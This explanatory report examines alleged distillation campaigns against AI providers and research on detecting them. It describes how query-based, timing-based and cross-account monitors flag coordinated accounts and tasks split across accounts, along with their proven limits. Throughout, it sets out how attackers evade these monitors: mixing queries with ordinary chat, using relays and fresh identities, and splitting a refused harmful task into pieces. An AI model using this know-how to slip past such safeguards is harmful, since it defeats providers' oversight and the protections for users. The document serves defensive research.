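IBTimes UK points out that nobody has independently published server logs, account records or training data that establish the alleged campaigns against GPT-6 Astra. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI "did not offer hard evidence" for its claim about Moonshot's role in the July campaign. OpenAI was not sure that all the operators it saw were one actor, and it didn't say how many of the users had ties to Moonshot. A linked group of 15,000 users might therefore include several coalitions.

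Anthropic and OpenAI also have reasons to emphasize the threat, in part because they compete with the companies they accuse. Anthropic has consistently supported export restrictions on China, as Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) noted, and it used the campaigns to argue for them in its February post. OpenAI has also called for stronger export controls, according to 凤凰网.

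The government had diplomatic interests of its own. In April, Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science and technology office, accused Chinese entities in a memo of using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts", according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that the memo appeared shortly before President Trump was due to seek economic concessions in Beijing. The Chinese embassy called the claims "pure slander", PC Gamer reported.

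These interests don't make the allegations false, and some of the evidence comes from outside the companies. In August, independent researchers showed that it had been possible to recover hidden reasoning from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI confirmed the weaknesses the researchers found. This supports the claim that such copying was possible, but it doesn't show who did it. OpenAI and Anthropic have both accused Moonshot and DeepSeek, but the two companies exchange findings about suspected copiers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than independent accusations would be.

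Large networks of linked accounts probably extracted answers from these models, since several companies describe similar networks and give specific numbers and dates. The public has much less evidence for judging whether the networks have been attributed to the right parties.

### How much the copying helped

NSA, CISA and FBI allege that the Chinese companies copied models, and call this copying the "core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. Their argument rests partly on the size of the campaigns, but the number of exchanges doesn't show how much a model improved.

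At least one claim in the advisory also conflicts with the models' release dates. The agencies say GPT-5 was among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, after that period had ended and months after R1 came out. The mistake doesn't disprove the broader accusation, but it weakens the advisory as evidence of how DeepSeek built R1.

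The agencies say Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Moonshot denied in July that it had created K3 through distillation. Tom's Hardware reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thought that month it was too soon to know whether Moonshot had copied OpenAI's models. Anthropic's account of the Moonshot relay doesn't settle whether K3 was trained on Fable's data, because the vast majority of the relay's requests went to Anthropic's Opus models.

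Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to help train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. It also says its own research found that distillation can produce significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. That makes a benefit plausible, but it doesn't show how much of Qwen's performance came from copying rather than from Alibaba's own research, data and computing power.

Some of the counted exchanges weren't attempts to collect new answers. Anthropic attributed over 3 million exchanges over ten days in June to Zhipu, which used most of them to clean up material it had already extracted. Xiaomi allegedly used Claude to judge the quality of some answers. Both uses could help a company train a model, but a running total would count them the same as requests for new training examples.

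An OpenAI experiment suggests that the value of stolen reasoning also depends on what the copier does next. The company trained two copies of the same student model on programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks, one with the teacher's exact reasoning and the other with the summaries that ordinary users see. The student given the exact reasoning usually performed better after initial training, according to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*. After further training, it was ahead only when both students could use the most computing power tested. With less, the student trained on summaries did better.

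## Detecting model copying spread over unlinked accounts

Anthropic connected many of the accounts in its cases through payment methods, request metadata and other evidence unrelated to the content of their queries. Without such evidence, a provider has to rely on the queries themselves. Khilar's experiments with fifty coordinated accounts tested how much a provider can learn from queries alone. The study is a preprint by a single independent researcher, who wrote down 184 predictions before running the experiments and published all the outcomes, including those of the 74 predictions that failed.

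The monitor in the study examines all accounts together, one week at a time. Fifty accounts that collect mathematics answers for one copier may each look ordinary, but their queries are all skewed toward mathematics compared with those of other users. The monitor searches for a group of accounts whose queries are skewed in the same way.

### From queries to an alarm

The monitor starts by giving each account a topic fingerprint. It converts every query into an embedding, then applies about 300 random probes to the account's queries. Each probe turns a query into a hand on a clock face, at an angle that depends on the query's meaning, and adds up the hands:

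fingerprint = Σ e^(−iω·φ(x))

Here φ(x) is the embedding of query x, and ω sets the probe's direction and scale. Each term in the sum is an arrow of length 1. If an account sends 33 nearly identical queries in a week, the arrows point in nearly the same direction and their sum has a length of almost 33. If the queries are unrelated, the arrows mostly cancel out and the length is typically about √33, or 5.7. The angle of the sum depends on the topic, so together the probes record both what the account asks about and how narrow its range of topics is.

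Some topics are popular with everyone, so the monitor compares each fingerprint with traffic from the previous four weeks:

deviation = C^(−1/2) × (fingerprint − nμ) / √n

In this formula, n is the number of queries the account sent and μ is the average contribution of one ordinary query. The matrix C describes how those contributions normally vary, and its inverse square root rescales the result so that naturally variable topics don't dominate. For an account that sends ordinary queries, the result should differ from zero only by chance. Because the four-week reference moves forward, the monitor can follow gradual changes in what people ask.

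The next step is to find accounts that deviate in the same direction. Suppose each deviation had only two numbers instead of hundreds. Two campaign accounts have deviations of (6, 1) and (3, 0.5), and an unrelated student who asks only about chemistry has (0, 9). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products gives 18.5 for the two campaign accounts. The same calculation for the student's account with itself gives 81. A search that weights accounts by the size of their deviations can therefore pick out the student, who is unusual but isn't working with anyone.

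Khilar fixed this by leaving out each account's comparison with itself and dividing by size:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The two campaign accounts now have a similarity of 1, while the student's similarity to either is about 0.16. Khilar calls this version hollowed selection, but "direction-only search" is a plainer name. The method also subtracts the average deviation of all accounts that week, so a news event that everyone asks about doesn't look like a campaign.

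To find a suspect group, the monitor computes the leading eigenvector of the table of similarities, which gives each account a weight. The accounts that resemble one another most strongly get the largest weights. The monitor then selects the smallest set of accounts that carries half the total weight. In a variant, it examines up to 20 eigenvectors and keeps the group with the highest score.

The score compares how concentrated the group's pooled queries are on a broad topic with how concentrated they are at the level of near-duplicates:

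score = ln(broad concentration) − ln(fine concentration)

Unrelated queries have a concentration of 1 on both scales, so they score 0. A campaign whose queries have a broad concentration of 30 but contain no more near-duplicates than unrelated queries do would score ln 30, or 3.4. A company whose employees all paste the same template might have a broad concentration of 30 and a fine concentration of 15, for a score of only 0.7.

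Finally, the provider sets a threshold for raising an alarm by running the same procedure on whole past weeks and choosing a score that only 1% of the results exceed. Mixing accounts or queries from different weeks would break up the groups that ordinary users form and make the threshold too low. The provider also has to update the threshold as behavior changes. Thresholds that Khilar set once, using early weeks, produced false alarms 12% of the time in later weeks.

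### Why ordinary users set the limit

The search will always find some group, because ordinary users coordinate too. Hundreds of students may ask about the same problems before a homework deadline, and a company's scripts may send similar prompts from several accounts. A campaign is detectable only if it stands out more than the most coordinated group of ordinary users. Khilar calls this the benign-coordination barrier.

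Coordination among ordinary users can abruptly make copying much harder to detect. In a simulation with an image classifier and 100 accounts, the detectors caught every campaign when ordinary users did not coordinate, but none once a typical window contained one tight group of ten ordinary users. These groups' queries had concentrations of 83 to 159, compared with 26 to 30 for the campaigns.

Better software can't always overcome this. Suppose a group of ordinary users whose queries follow exactly the same statistical pattern as a campaign's appears in a share π of innocent weeks. If the monitor may raise a false alarm in at most a share α of innocent weeks, then

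detection rate ≤ α / π

With α at 1% and π at 10%, the monitor can catch at most 10% of campaigns. In 1,000 innocent weeks, the group appears in 100, and the monitor may raise at most ten false alarms. Even if all ten fall in those 100 weeks, the monitor flags the group only 10% of the time, and it can't flag an identical campaign more often.

*Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* calls a defense complete if honest clients can use the model freely, and sound if it catches copiers and prevents them from reconstructing the model. When honest and dishonest groups send the same queries, a monitor that sees only those queries cannot be both complete and sound.

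If campaign weeks differ from innocent weeks even slightly, the provider can eventually detect the campaign by accumulating evidence. The average time this takes is about

ln(1/α) / D weeks

D is the relative entropy between the two kinds of week, which measures how much evidence an average campaign week adds:

D = Σ P₁ ln(P₁ / P₀)

P₁ is the probability of a result in a campaign week, and P₀ is its probability in an innocent week. Suppose a provider records only whether the alarm went off. If it goes off in 50% of campaign weeks and 2% of innocent weeks, D is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.02) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.98), or 1.27. With α at 1%, ln(1/α) is 4.61, so detection takes about 3.6 weeks. If the alarm goes off in only 4% of campaign weeks, D falls to 0.008 and detection takes about 580 weeks, or 11 years, so a theoretically detectable campaign can finish before the provider detects it.

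The formula assumes that the weeks are independent, that the campaign continues unchanged and that the provider knows both sets of probabilities. A real provider doesn't know in advance how a campaign will behave. The version Khilar ran doesn't require this knowledge, but it limits the evidence from any one week to about 2.24. Two weeks give at most 4.48, short of the 4.61 needed, so even an obvious campaign takes about three weeks to confirm.

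Coordination among ordinary users varies over time. Khilar measured this by comparing the strongest shared lean in each real week with the strongest lean after shuffling that week's queries among accounts. A ratio of 1 would mean ordinary users were no more coordinated than chance. The ratio was 1.14 in the weeks used to develop the monitor and 2.22 in later weeks from the same chatbot. A provider could calculate this ratio from its own logs before deciding how much to rely on such a monitor.

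### Results on real chat logs

Khilar used English-language messages from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with a chatbot, and treated each scrambled IP address as an account. Khilar developed the monitor on about a million messages from April 2023 to April 2024, fixed every design choice, and then ran it once on 17 later weeks, from May to September 2024. That run is better evidence than the development results because nobody could have adjusted the monitor to suit those weeks.

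Most of the tests used windows of 64 to 252 accounts from a single week. To simulate a campaign, Khilar replaced 50 of them with colluding accounts that together sent about 1,640 queries a week. The table shows the share of windows in which each search raised an alarm in the 17 later weeks:

| Traffic in the window | Size-weighted search | Direction-only search | Multi-group search |
|---|---|---|---|
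| No campaign (false alarms) | 1.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Campaign using a mathematics dataset | 86% | 100% | 97% |
| Innocent benchmarking from ten accounts | 87% | 100% | 97% |
| Innocent benchmarking from three accounts | 88% | 34% | 93% |

The monitor caught 86% to 100% of the plain campaigns. Monitors that examined each account separately had caught almost no plain campaigns in the development weeks, so looking at accounts together helps. The direction-only search was also the only one of the three to catch campaigns in which half the queries were ordinary chat. It caught 50% to 57% of them in windows of this size and 96% when a window included all of a week's active accounts.

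The false alarm rate was 1.8% a week, nearly twice the intended 1%. At that rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in 16 weeks is 1 − 0.982¹⁶, or about 25%, which matches how often innocent 16-week runs set off an alarm. The true rate could differ because the windows within a week share many of the same users. For each search, only two or three of the 17 weeks contained any false alarms, so a few unusual weeks could change the result.

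Keeping the threshold accurate was harder for several other detectors. In Khilar's tests, a version of Liu and colleagues' traffic-window detector raised false alarms in 11.6% of innocent windows from the development weeks, compared with 0.3% in its original tests. The original tests didn't involve comparing new weeks with old ones, which a monitor in use must do.

All three searches flagged benchmarking from ten accounts about as often as copying, because the monitor detects any group whose queries concentrate on a topic other users rarely ask about. The direction-only search flagged benchmarking less often when only three accounts took part, because it responds to many accounts whose queries are skewed in the same direction.

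Other experiments on the development weeks support this explanation. Khilar designed the score assuming that machine-generated training sets would have a distinctive structure, but the monitor caught 94% of campaigns that used human-written mathematics questions and only 79% of those that used generated ones. Detection also depends on the copier having a narrow subject. The size-weighted search caught 62% of campaigns that used programming prompts, but only 1% of those that used a broad mix of instructions. This gap is serious because a laboratory copying a general-purpose model may want answers on many subjects.

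An alarm also identifies only part of a campaign. When the size-weighted search caught a campaign in the development weeks, 94% to 100% of the accounts it flagged were colluding, but it flagged only 12% to 31% of the colluding accounts, or about 6 to 15 in a campaign of 50. A reviewer would have a short, mostly correct list to investigate.

Khilar also tested attacks on the monitor. The most damaging one cut the direction-only search's detection rate from 98% to 32%, and the other two searches did worse.

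### The capability a hidden campaign gives up

A copier who avoids detection may have to settle for less useful answers. Khilar measured this by training SmolLM, a model that starts with little mathematical skill, on the prompts and answers that each kind of campaign would collect. A plain campaign of 3,000 queries raised the model's score by 10.4 percentage points, while the best campaign that escaped every detector raised it by 4.4 points, or 42% as much.

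Those campaigns lost value because they ran short of prompts that were both useful for training and typical of real users. The theory predicts a shortage of this kind. Suppose a share p of ordinary queries would be useful to the copier. Against an ideal monitor that knew which accounts to watch, a copier sending n queries could include only about

√(2p(1 − p) × n × ln(1/α))

useful queries beyond the pn that ordinary users would send anyway. About 1.5% of WildChat queries were useful in this sense. Over 12 weeks at 1,640 queries a week, n is 19,680 and the formula allows about 51 extra queries. Adding the 291 that ordinary users would have sent gives a total of about 342, while every query in a plain campaign could be useful. A real monitor doesn't know which accounts to watch, so a copier could collect more than that without being noticed.

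Even 342 useful answers could be enough for some student models. The Qwen model, which stopped improving after 100 examples, gained as much from campaigns mixed with ordinary chat as from plain ones. Hiding a campaign this way reduces the copier's gains only when the student can still improve a lot.

A copier can gain a lot before an alarm. The median plain campaign set off its first alarm in the first week. By then it had sent about 1,640 queries, enough to raise the SmolLM model's score by an estimated 8.8 points. Under the stricter rule, which takes three weeks to confirm a campaign, the gain had reached 12.7 points. Blocking the accounts at that stage would stop further copying, but the copier would keep the answers already collected.

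The 42% figure comes from one small student model and one subject, so it isn't a general ceiling. Of the 400 test problems, the student solved about 18 more after the best hidden campaign and about 42 more after the plain one. A copier who could produce more user-like prompts might also keep more of the gain, since the study used a small model (1.5 billion parameters) to write them. Still, the experiment gives good reason to think that hiding can reduce what a copier gains.

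### Campaigns that make up a small share of accounts

The colluding accounts in the main tests made up 14% to 50% of each window. On a service with 100,000 accounts, fifty colluding accounts would be 0.05%. Khilar found no detector that could both catch campaigns and keep false alarms low when colluding accounts made up 2.5% of the population or less. The 25,000 accounts in Anthropic's June allegation against Alibaba would make up 2.5% of a service with a million accounts.

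To find out why detection failed, Khilar kept the campaign at fifty accounts and increased the number of ordinary ones. As the campaign's share of accounts fell from 20% to 0.5%, the size-weighted search went from catching every campaign to catching none. But when Khilar gave the monitor the right fifty accounts, their score exceeded the threshold every time. Detection had failed because the search picked the wrong group of accounts, even though the evidence was still present in the queries.

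The multi-group search partly solved this problem. It found 93% to 100% of plain campaigns in populations of up to 10,000 accounts, but only under oracle thresholds, which Khilar chose using the innocent test windows. A provider can't do that because it has to set the threshold before the week begins. When Khilar set the thresholds from earlier data, the best version's detection rate varied from 53% to 100%, with a false-alarm rate of 5%.

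These larger populations may also have been easier to search than real ones. WildChat has fewer than 10,000 active accounts in any single week, so Khilar combined accounts from different weeks of the year. Mixing weeks breaks up groups of users who respond to the same deadline or news event, which are the groups most likely to hide a campaign.

A provider couldn't solve the problem by dividing its users into small batches. When each batch contained just one colluding account, every detector failed in all 352 tests, because no batch contained a group to find.

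WildChat has other limitations as a stand-in for a commercial service. Its users were chatting with a free chatbot, while a company's software may send thousands of requests a day. Its IP addresses are only a rough substitute for accounts. Khilar also excluded accounts with only a few queries a week, which a patient copier might use. Only AI providers have the logs needed to test the monitor on realistic traffic.

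### Relays and the limits of query monitoring

Relays avoid the shortage of useful, natural-looking prompts that limited the hidden campaigns, because their customers write the requests. The copier only has to save the answers.

The α/π limit explains why this may defeat any monitor that relies on queries alone. If groups of ordinary users produce the same statistical pattern as the relay's accounts every week, π is 1, and a monitor with a 1% false-alarm limit can't catch the relay more than 1% of the time, which is no better than raising alarms at random. Collecting more weeks of data wouldn't help, because D would be zero.

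This conclusion depends on relayed traffic matching ordinary traffic exactly, but Khilar didn't simulate a relay to check this. In the experiment closest to a relay, fifty accounts sent random prompts taken from real users, and the direction-only search never raised an alarm. However, the monitor still ranked a window containing those accounts above an innocent window with an AUC of 0.88, probably because an account that mixes many strangers' prompts is less focused than a real person's.

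Khilar regards this as a side effect of how the study assembled the accounts. But a relay also mixes requests from strangers, so its accounts could have the same odd quality. If they do, a provider that combined evidence over many weeks might detect some relays. Khilar considers a relay simulation the most important remaining experiment.

### Starting from a few known accounts

Query monitoring becomes much more useful once a provider has identified part of a campaign by other means. Khilar gave the monitor 30% of a campaign's accounts and had it add the 50 accounts that leaned most strongly in the same direction. This recovered 96% to 100% of the colluding accounts in populations of 2,500 to 10,000. Searching populations of that size without any known accounts had not produced usable results. The known accounts provide a direction to search in, so the monitor no longer has to distinguish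 the campaign from many other coordinated groups.

This test was also idealized, because Khilar used oracle thresholds and told the monitor how large the campaign was. If a provider knows 15 of 50 colluding accounts and adds 50 more to its list of suspects, at least 15 of the 65 must belong to innocent users. A real provider wouldn't know when to stop adding accounts, so it would need to check each one before acting.

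The known accounts could be ones that share a payment card or that set off an alarm that is rarely wrong. In October 2026, The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reported Anthropic's claim that its safeguards had a false-positive rate below 0.1%. It is unclear from the article whether that rate is per account or per request. If an alarm like this caught even a fifth of a campaign's accounts, the provider could use them to look for the rest.

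Timing can help with that search when the questions themselves give nothing away. Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, studied the software that decides which account sends each request. Suppose eight programs share forty accounts, and each program waits for an answer before sending its next request. Different accounts become busy from moment to moment, but the number in use never exceeds eight and stays fairly steady. With forty unrelated customers, that number would vary much more. The following ratio captures the difference:

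R = (variance of the total number of requests in progress) / (sum of the variances for each account)

R is about 1 for unrelated customers, whose activity varies independently. If the eight programs are each busy 80% of the time, R is about 0.2. The calculation uses only request start and finish times, so the provider doesn't need to read any prompts.

In Khilar's tests, the provider began with 20% of a group's accounts and ranked the rest by how well their timing fitted. For several common ways of distributing requests, the ranking reached an AUC of 0.92 to 1.00 within 20 minutes. Some of these tests used logs from Chutes, a live model-serving platform, with 1,611 to 3,069 real accounts. Other ways of distributing requests gave much weaker results, and for one the ranking was no better than chance.

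A ranking with a high AUC can still put many innocent accounts near the top, because innocent accounts greatly outnumber colluding ones. In an earlier test with 703 accounts, one ranking had an AUC of 0.97, but when as many top-ranked accounts were selected as there were accounts in the campaign, only 72% of them belonged to it. Timing also can't distinguish a campaign from a legitimate company that spreads its work over several accounts. The simulated company's accounts were the easiest of all to find, with an AUC of 1.00.

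Searching by timing without any known accounts worked in the laboratory but failed to find the simulated campaigns that Khilar inserted into the Chutes logs. The analysis of the logs did find two real groups, of 46 and 56 accounts, that appeared to be relays because their members took turns and sent almost equal numbers of requests. Timing may reveal some relays that a query monitor would miss, although it can't show whether anyone was keeping the answers. Other relays produce the same timing as independent customers, and Khilar proves that no timing test can flag those relays more often than it wrongly flags independent customers.

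## Detecting a refused task spread over unlinked accounts

When someone splits a refused task across unlinked accounts, the requests are too few to find by searching for a topic, so a monitor has to detect that particular requests fit together. In May 2026, Brown and colleagues described a monitor that often does this. In August, Sun and colleagues proved that, under less favorable assumptions, no monitor can do it without also turning away many ordinary users.

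### One request's path through a cross-account monitor

Brown and colleagues designed their monitor for a service whose customers use agents to write and run software. It handles each new request in four steps:

1. A language model reads the current session and gives it a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. The monitor converts the session into an embedding and compares it with the centers of existing clusters, which hold similar sessions from any account. The session joins the closest cluster, or starts a new one if no center is similar enough.
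3. Each cluster keeps its most suspicious sessions, without duplicates. The monitor adds up the k highest scores.
4. If the total passes a threshold, and at least k earlier sessions each exceed a minimum score, a second language model reads the collected evidence and decides whether to allow the request. The second model also reviews any request that looks suspicious by itself but not suspicious enough to refuse outright.

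Suppose the provider refuses single requests that score above 0.8, sets k at 5 and sends a cluster for review when its total passes 2. Five sessions from five accounts score 0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. None would be refused alone, but their scores total 2.2, so the second model reads the sessions together. The provider instructs it to give more weight to matching evidence from several sessions than to repetition within one.

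The monitor compares each request with the cluster centers instead of every stored session, and few requests reach the second model, so most users notice almost no delay.

### Detection in simulated traffic

To create the attacks, the researchers gave difficult security exercises to gpt-oss-120b, a freely downloadable model that couldn't solve any of them alone. When it could delegate pieces to separate sessions of GPT-5.2, a stronger model, it solved 37% to 40% of them. The monitor had access only to the GPT-5.2 sessions.

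The researchers mixed these sessions with innocent conversations from public coding-agent and web-chat records, using ten or 100 innocent conversations for every attack conversation. They tested each of 50 attacks five times, with a new sample of innocent conversations each time. For comparison, they ran a standard monitor that used the same language model but judged one session at a time. An attack counted as caught once a monitor refused any of its requests.

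| Innocent conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Attacks caught | Innocent conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Single-session | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Cross-account | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Single-session | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Cross-account | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Single-session | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Cross-account | 85.0% | 4.30% |

The cross-account monitor did better than the single-session monitor in every comparison. In the heavier traffic, it disturbed fewer than half as many innocent conversations when both caught 85% of attacks. The single-session monitor did much better here than in the researchers' first experiment, where it caught only 20% of distributed attacks. This is probably because the tasks and scoring were different. The researchers added a second set of exercises and counted an attack as caught after a single refusal.

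The cross-account monitor also reduced the time to detection by about 30%, from 37.2 harmful steps to 25.4. Part of that improvement comes from missing fewer attacks, because the researchers assigned each missed attack a detection time equal to its full length. The cross-account monitor caught 85.0% of attacks, compared with 68.3% in the other setting.

Brown and colleagues report that the advantage narrows as innocent traffic grows very large. The table doesn't show this clearly, because the gap was 6 to 12 percentage points in the lighter traffic and 11 in the heavier, at different false-alarm rates. But a real service would probably have far more than 100 innocent conversations for each attack conversation. Each cluster would then contain more innocent sessions, and the most suspicious-looking of them could crowd out the attacker's.

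Six people with full access to the monitor's scores and clusters also spent two months attacking it, in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user names. They found ways to delay detection and increase false alarms, so the researchers changed how the monitor groups and stores evidence. The monitor flagged requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. It also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because people reused variations of the same attempt under different names. The researchers still conclude that a determined attacker can hide some of the evidence and complete part of a task.

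### TwinGate

*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the provider has no reliable account information. Its monitor, also called TwinGate, receives a single anonymous stream of requests. Ordinary embeddings work poorly because pieces of the same task can be about different subjects. The researchers therefore trained a neural network on pieces of known harmful tasks to place pieces of the same task closer together and ordinary requests farther from them.

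TwinGate blocks a new request if this network places it close enough to any earlier one. Before this comparison, a second network, which the researchers left unchanged, checks whether the request nearly repeats an earlier one. If it does, TwinGate repeats its earlier decision, so popular harmless questions don't trigger alarms just because many people ask them.

The researchers built a collection of 3.62 million requests and tested TwinGate on harmful tasks it hadn't seen in training. It blocked at least one piece in more than 76% of these tasks, and it blocked fewer than 0.2% of benign requests. In one test, the first block came at the 2.65th piece on average, so the attacker usually had one or two answers already. Attackers who knew exactly how TwinGate worked succeeded at most 18% of the time, compared with 99% without any protection.

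The benign requests came from general collections of instructions and chats, and the researchers didn't match them to what the attackers needed. So the 0.2% doesn't measure how TwinGate would treat an ordinary user who wants the same answer as an attacker. The August study, also led by TwinGate's first author, Bowen Sun, concentrates on those users.

### Two identical logs

Sun and colleagues' proof builds on their two imaginary worlds, in which the answers to pieces A, B and C of a harmful task go either to one attacker or to three strangers. The provider can see the first three columns of this table but neither of the last two:

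| Time | Account group | Request | Recipient if one attacker sent all three | Recipient if three strangers sent them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | 1 | Piece A | The attacker | Ana |
| 9:20 | 2 | Piece B | The attacker | Ben |
| 9:45 | 3 | Piece C | The attacker | Chloe |

If the same monitor runs on both versions, it has the same information at 9:00 in each, so it makes the same decision. If it relies partly on chance, we assume it gets the same random numbers both times. At 9:20 the log is still identical, including the monitor's first decision, so its second decision is also the same. The same is true at 9:45 and for every later request. A monitor that blocks piece C to stop the attacker must therefore also block Chloe's request when the users are strangers.

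Sun and colleagues prove that suspicion scores, embeddings, summaries and draft answers add nothing if the monitor computes them from the log, because they too come out the same in both versions. A better language model therefore wouldn't help. The provider would need evidence from outside the log, such as a reliable identity check or a record of what someone did with the answers.

The proof shows that both explanations are possible, but they need not be equally likely. If innocent users almost never asked for all three pieces, a provider could reasonably suspect an attack. How useful a monitor is therefore depends on how often ordinary users ask for what attackers need. Similarly, coordination among ordinary users limits the detection of copying in Khilar's analysis.

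### The price of stopping an attack

Sun and colleagues calculated how many ordinary users a provider must turn away to reach a given level of protection. Suppose ten ordinary users and one attacker request piece A, and nothing in the log distinguishes them. To block the attacker with probability r, the monitor must also block each ordinary request with probability r, which means blocking 10r ordinary requests on average.

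The attacker needs every piece, so the provider only has to withhold one. To refuse as few benign requests as possible, it should withhold the piece that matches the fewest of them. That number is d for each task, and D is the sum of d over all the tasks the provider wants to protect. Since the provider doesn't know which task an attacker will choose, it must protect each with the same probability r, which means refusing D × r benign requests on average.

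If B is the average number of matched benign requests the provider is willing to block during one campaign, then r is at most B/D, and

attack success = max(0, 1 − B/D)

This is the lowest success rate that any monitor can guarantee across all the tasks. A provider can reach it by making a single random draw for the campaign. With probability B/D, the provider blocks every request for the cheapest piece of every task, and otherwise it blocks nothing.

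Suppose a provider protects two tasks. The first needs three pieces, which 40, 10 and 25 ordinary users also request. The second needs two pieces, which 30 and 50 ordinary users also request. The least-requested pieces of the two tasks have 10 and 30 matched requests, so D is 10 + 30 = 40. If the provider blocks ten ordinary requests on average, the attacker still has a 75% chance of success. Capping blocks at 1% of the 155 matched requests limits B to 1.55, which leaves the attacker a 96% chance. To stop every attack, the provider would have to block 40 of the 155 requests, or 26%.

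The formula assumes that the attacker gets one attempt at each piece and that tasks don't share pieces. If tasks do share pieces, protecting them is somewhat easier, because one block can disrupt several tasks.

### Ten policies on 91 tasks

To test the theory, Sun and colleagues began with 500 synthetic programming tasks related to cyberattacks, which they ran only in an isolated environment. They kept a task only if commercial models refused it when asked directly, the attacker's own model couldn't complete it without help, and a commercial model answered every piece correctly when asked for it separately.

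The researchers then had language models rewrite the pieces as requests from people with harmless purposes. They kept a rewritten request only if its answer passed the same software tests as the answer to the original. The main dataset contains the 91 tasks that had at least ten of these matching requests for every piece, for a total of 11,393 benign requests. They rotated which of the matching requests belonged to the attacker, so a policy couldn't succeed by recognizing a particular wording.

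For these tasks D is 1,998, so even a monitor that recognized every piece perfectly would have to block 17.54% of the 11,393 matched requests to stop every attack. Under a 1% cap, B is about 114, and the attacker would still succeed 94% of the time. A provider could do better on average by protecting only the tasks that take the fewest blocked requests to disrupt. Disrupting a quarter of the tasks this way would mean blocking 2.23% of matched requests.

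The researchers compared ten policies, including no defense at all. A policy could wrongly block at most 1% of matched requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. Three of the policies were capability ledgers, which look for a request that would complete a task:

- The written ledger has one language model describe each request neutrally and a second judge whether the descriptions add up to a harmful task.
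- The matching ledger compares each request with a list of the 365 known pieces and records the closest.
- The exact ledger receives the correct piece for every request from the researchers, which no real provider could expect.

The researchers chose each policy's thresholds on separate tasks, then tested it on 21 similarly constructed tasks and 23 from families not used to develop any of the policies. The table shows the results when the attacker had one attempt at each piece. Every policy stayed within the cap for unrelated requests.

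| Policy | Attack success, similar tasks | Matched requests blocked | Attack success, new tasks | Matched requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Text classifier | 94.6% | 1.3% | 100% | 0% |
| Guard model | 100% | 0% | 99.0% | 0.3% |
| TwinGate | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Clustering, after Brown and colleagues | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Running summary of related requests | 97.6% | 0.6% | 2.5% | 64.7% |
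| Judge with descriptions of harmful tasks | 94.4% | 1.4% | 48.6% | 19.0% |
| Written ledger | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Matching ledger | 93.9% | 1.4% | 83.5% | 4.6% |
| Exact ledger, all users together | 0% | 22.3% | 0% | 25.5% |

No policy that stayed within both caps reliably stopped attacks, and the best of them let 97.6% of attacks on the similar tasks succeed. Sun and colleagues also tested a reference policy that had information on who was pooling answers. It stopped every attack by withholding the last piece from the attacker, and it blocked no ordinary requests.

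The exact ledger shows why understanding the requests isn't enough. If it totals pieces across all users, unrelated users soon collect most of a task between them, and the ledger then refuses the remaining piece to everyone. If it keeps a separate total for each linked group, it blocks no ordinary users, but an attacker who uses a new identity for every piece always succeeds.

The ledger covering all users also blocks more requests than the theoretical minimum because it has no information about later requests. It blocks whichever piece comes last, even if blocking another piece would have affected fewer users. On one set of 2,167 matched requests, it blocked 22.4%, while a policy with advance information about all requests could have stopped every attack by blocking 17.1%.

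Choosing different thresholds didn't solve the problem either. Across 1,381 settings on the new tasks, the median policy blocked the attacker's requests only 1.03 times as often as the matched benign ones. Five of the eight scoring methods separated relevant pieces from unrelated traffic with AUCs of 0.97 to 0.99, but they didn't identify who would combine the answers.

The test is weak evidence about the original monitors built by Brown and colleagues and by the TwinGate researchers. The clustering policy used a small language model that read only the first 400 characters of each request. Almost every matched request began with a longer passage of background text, so the model rarely reached the question. The version of TwinGate in the table also read only a small part of each request. Sun and colleagues corrected this in a follow-up test, but TwinGate still couldn't block any attacks within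 both caps. The exact ledger gives the strongest support for their conclusion because its results don't depend on how well a model reads.

### Stable groups and second attempts

The 17.54% figure applies when ordinary users, like the attacker, appear under fresh identities. A provider does much better if ordinary requests for each piece keep coming from the same recognizable group. For one chosen piece of each task, it can then block the first request from any unfamiliar group and let that group's later requests through. This stops an attacker who uses a new identity and has only one attempt, and it blocks about 0.80% of matched requests.

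Most services probably fall between those two cases. Sun and colleagues generated 800 intermediate groupings and applied the same rule under a 1% cap on matched requests. The median attack success rate was 80%, and 90% of the groupings had rates between 36% and 91%.

Letting people try again after a block removes much of the advantage of stable groups. If everyone can make up to R attempts, the formula becomes

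attack success = max(0, 1 − β / (d × (R − (R − 1)β)))

Here β is the share of benign requests the provider is willing to block, and d is now the share it would have to block to stop every attack in one attempt. With d at 0.80% and β at 1%, the attacker never succeeds in one attempt. With two attempts the success rate is 37%, and with 16 it is 92%.

The provider has to block all R attempts to keep a piece from the attacker. Ordinary users also retry, so each person the provider turns away can add R blocked requests to the total. But if the provider counts each ordinary user once, and only when all their attempts fail, the theoretical total no longer rises with R.

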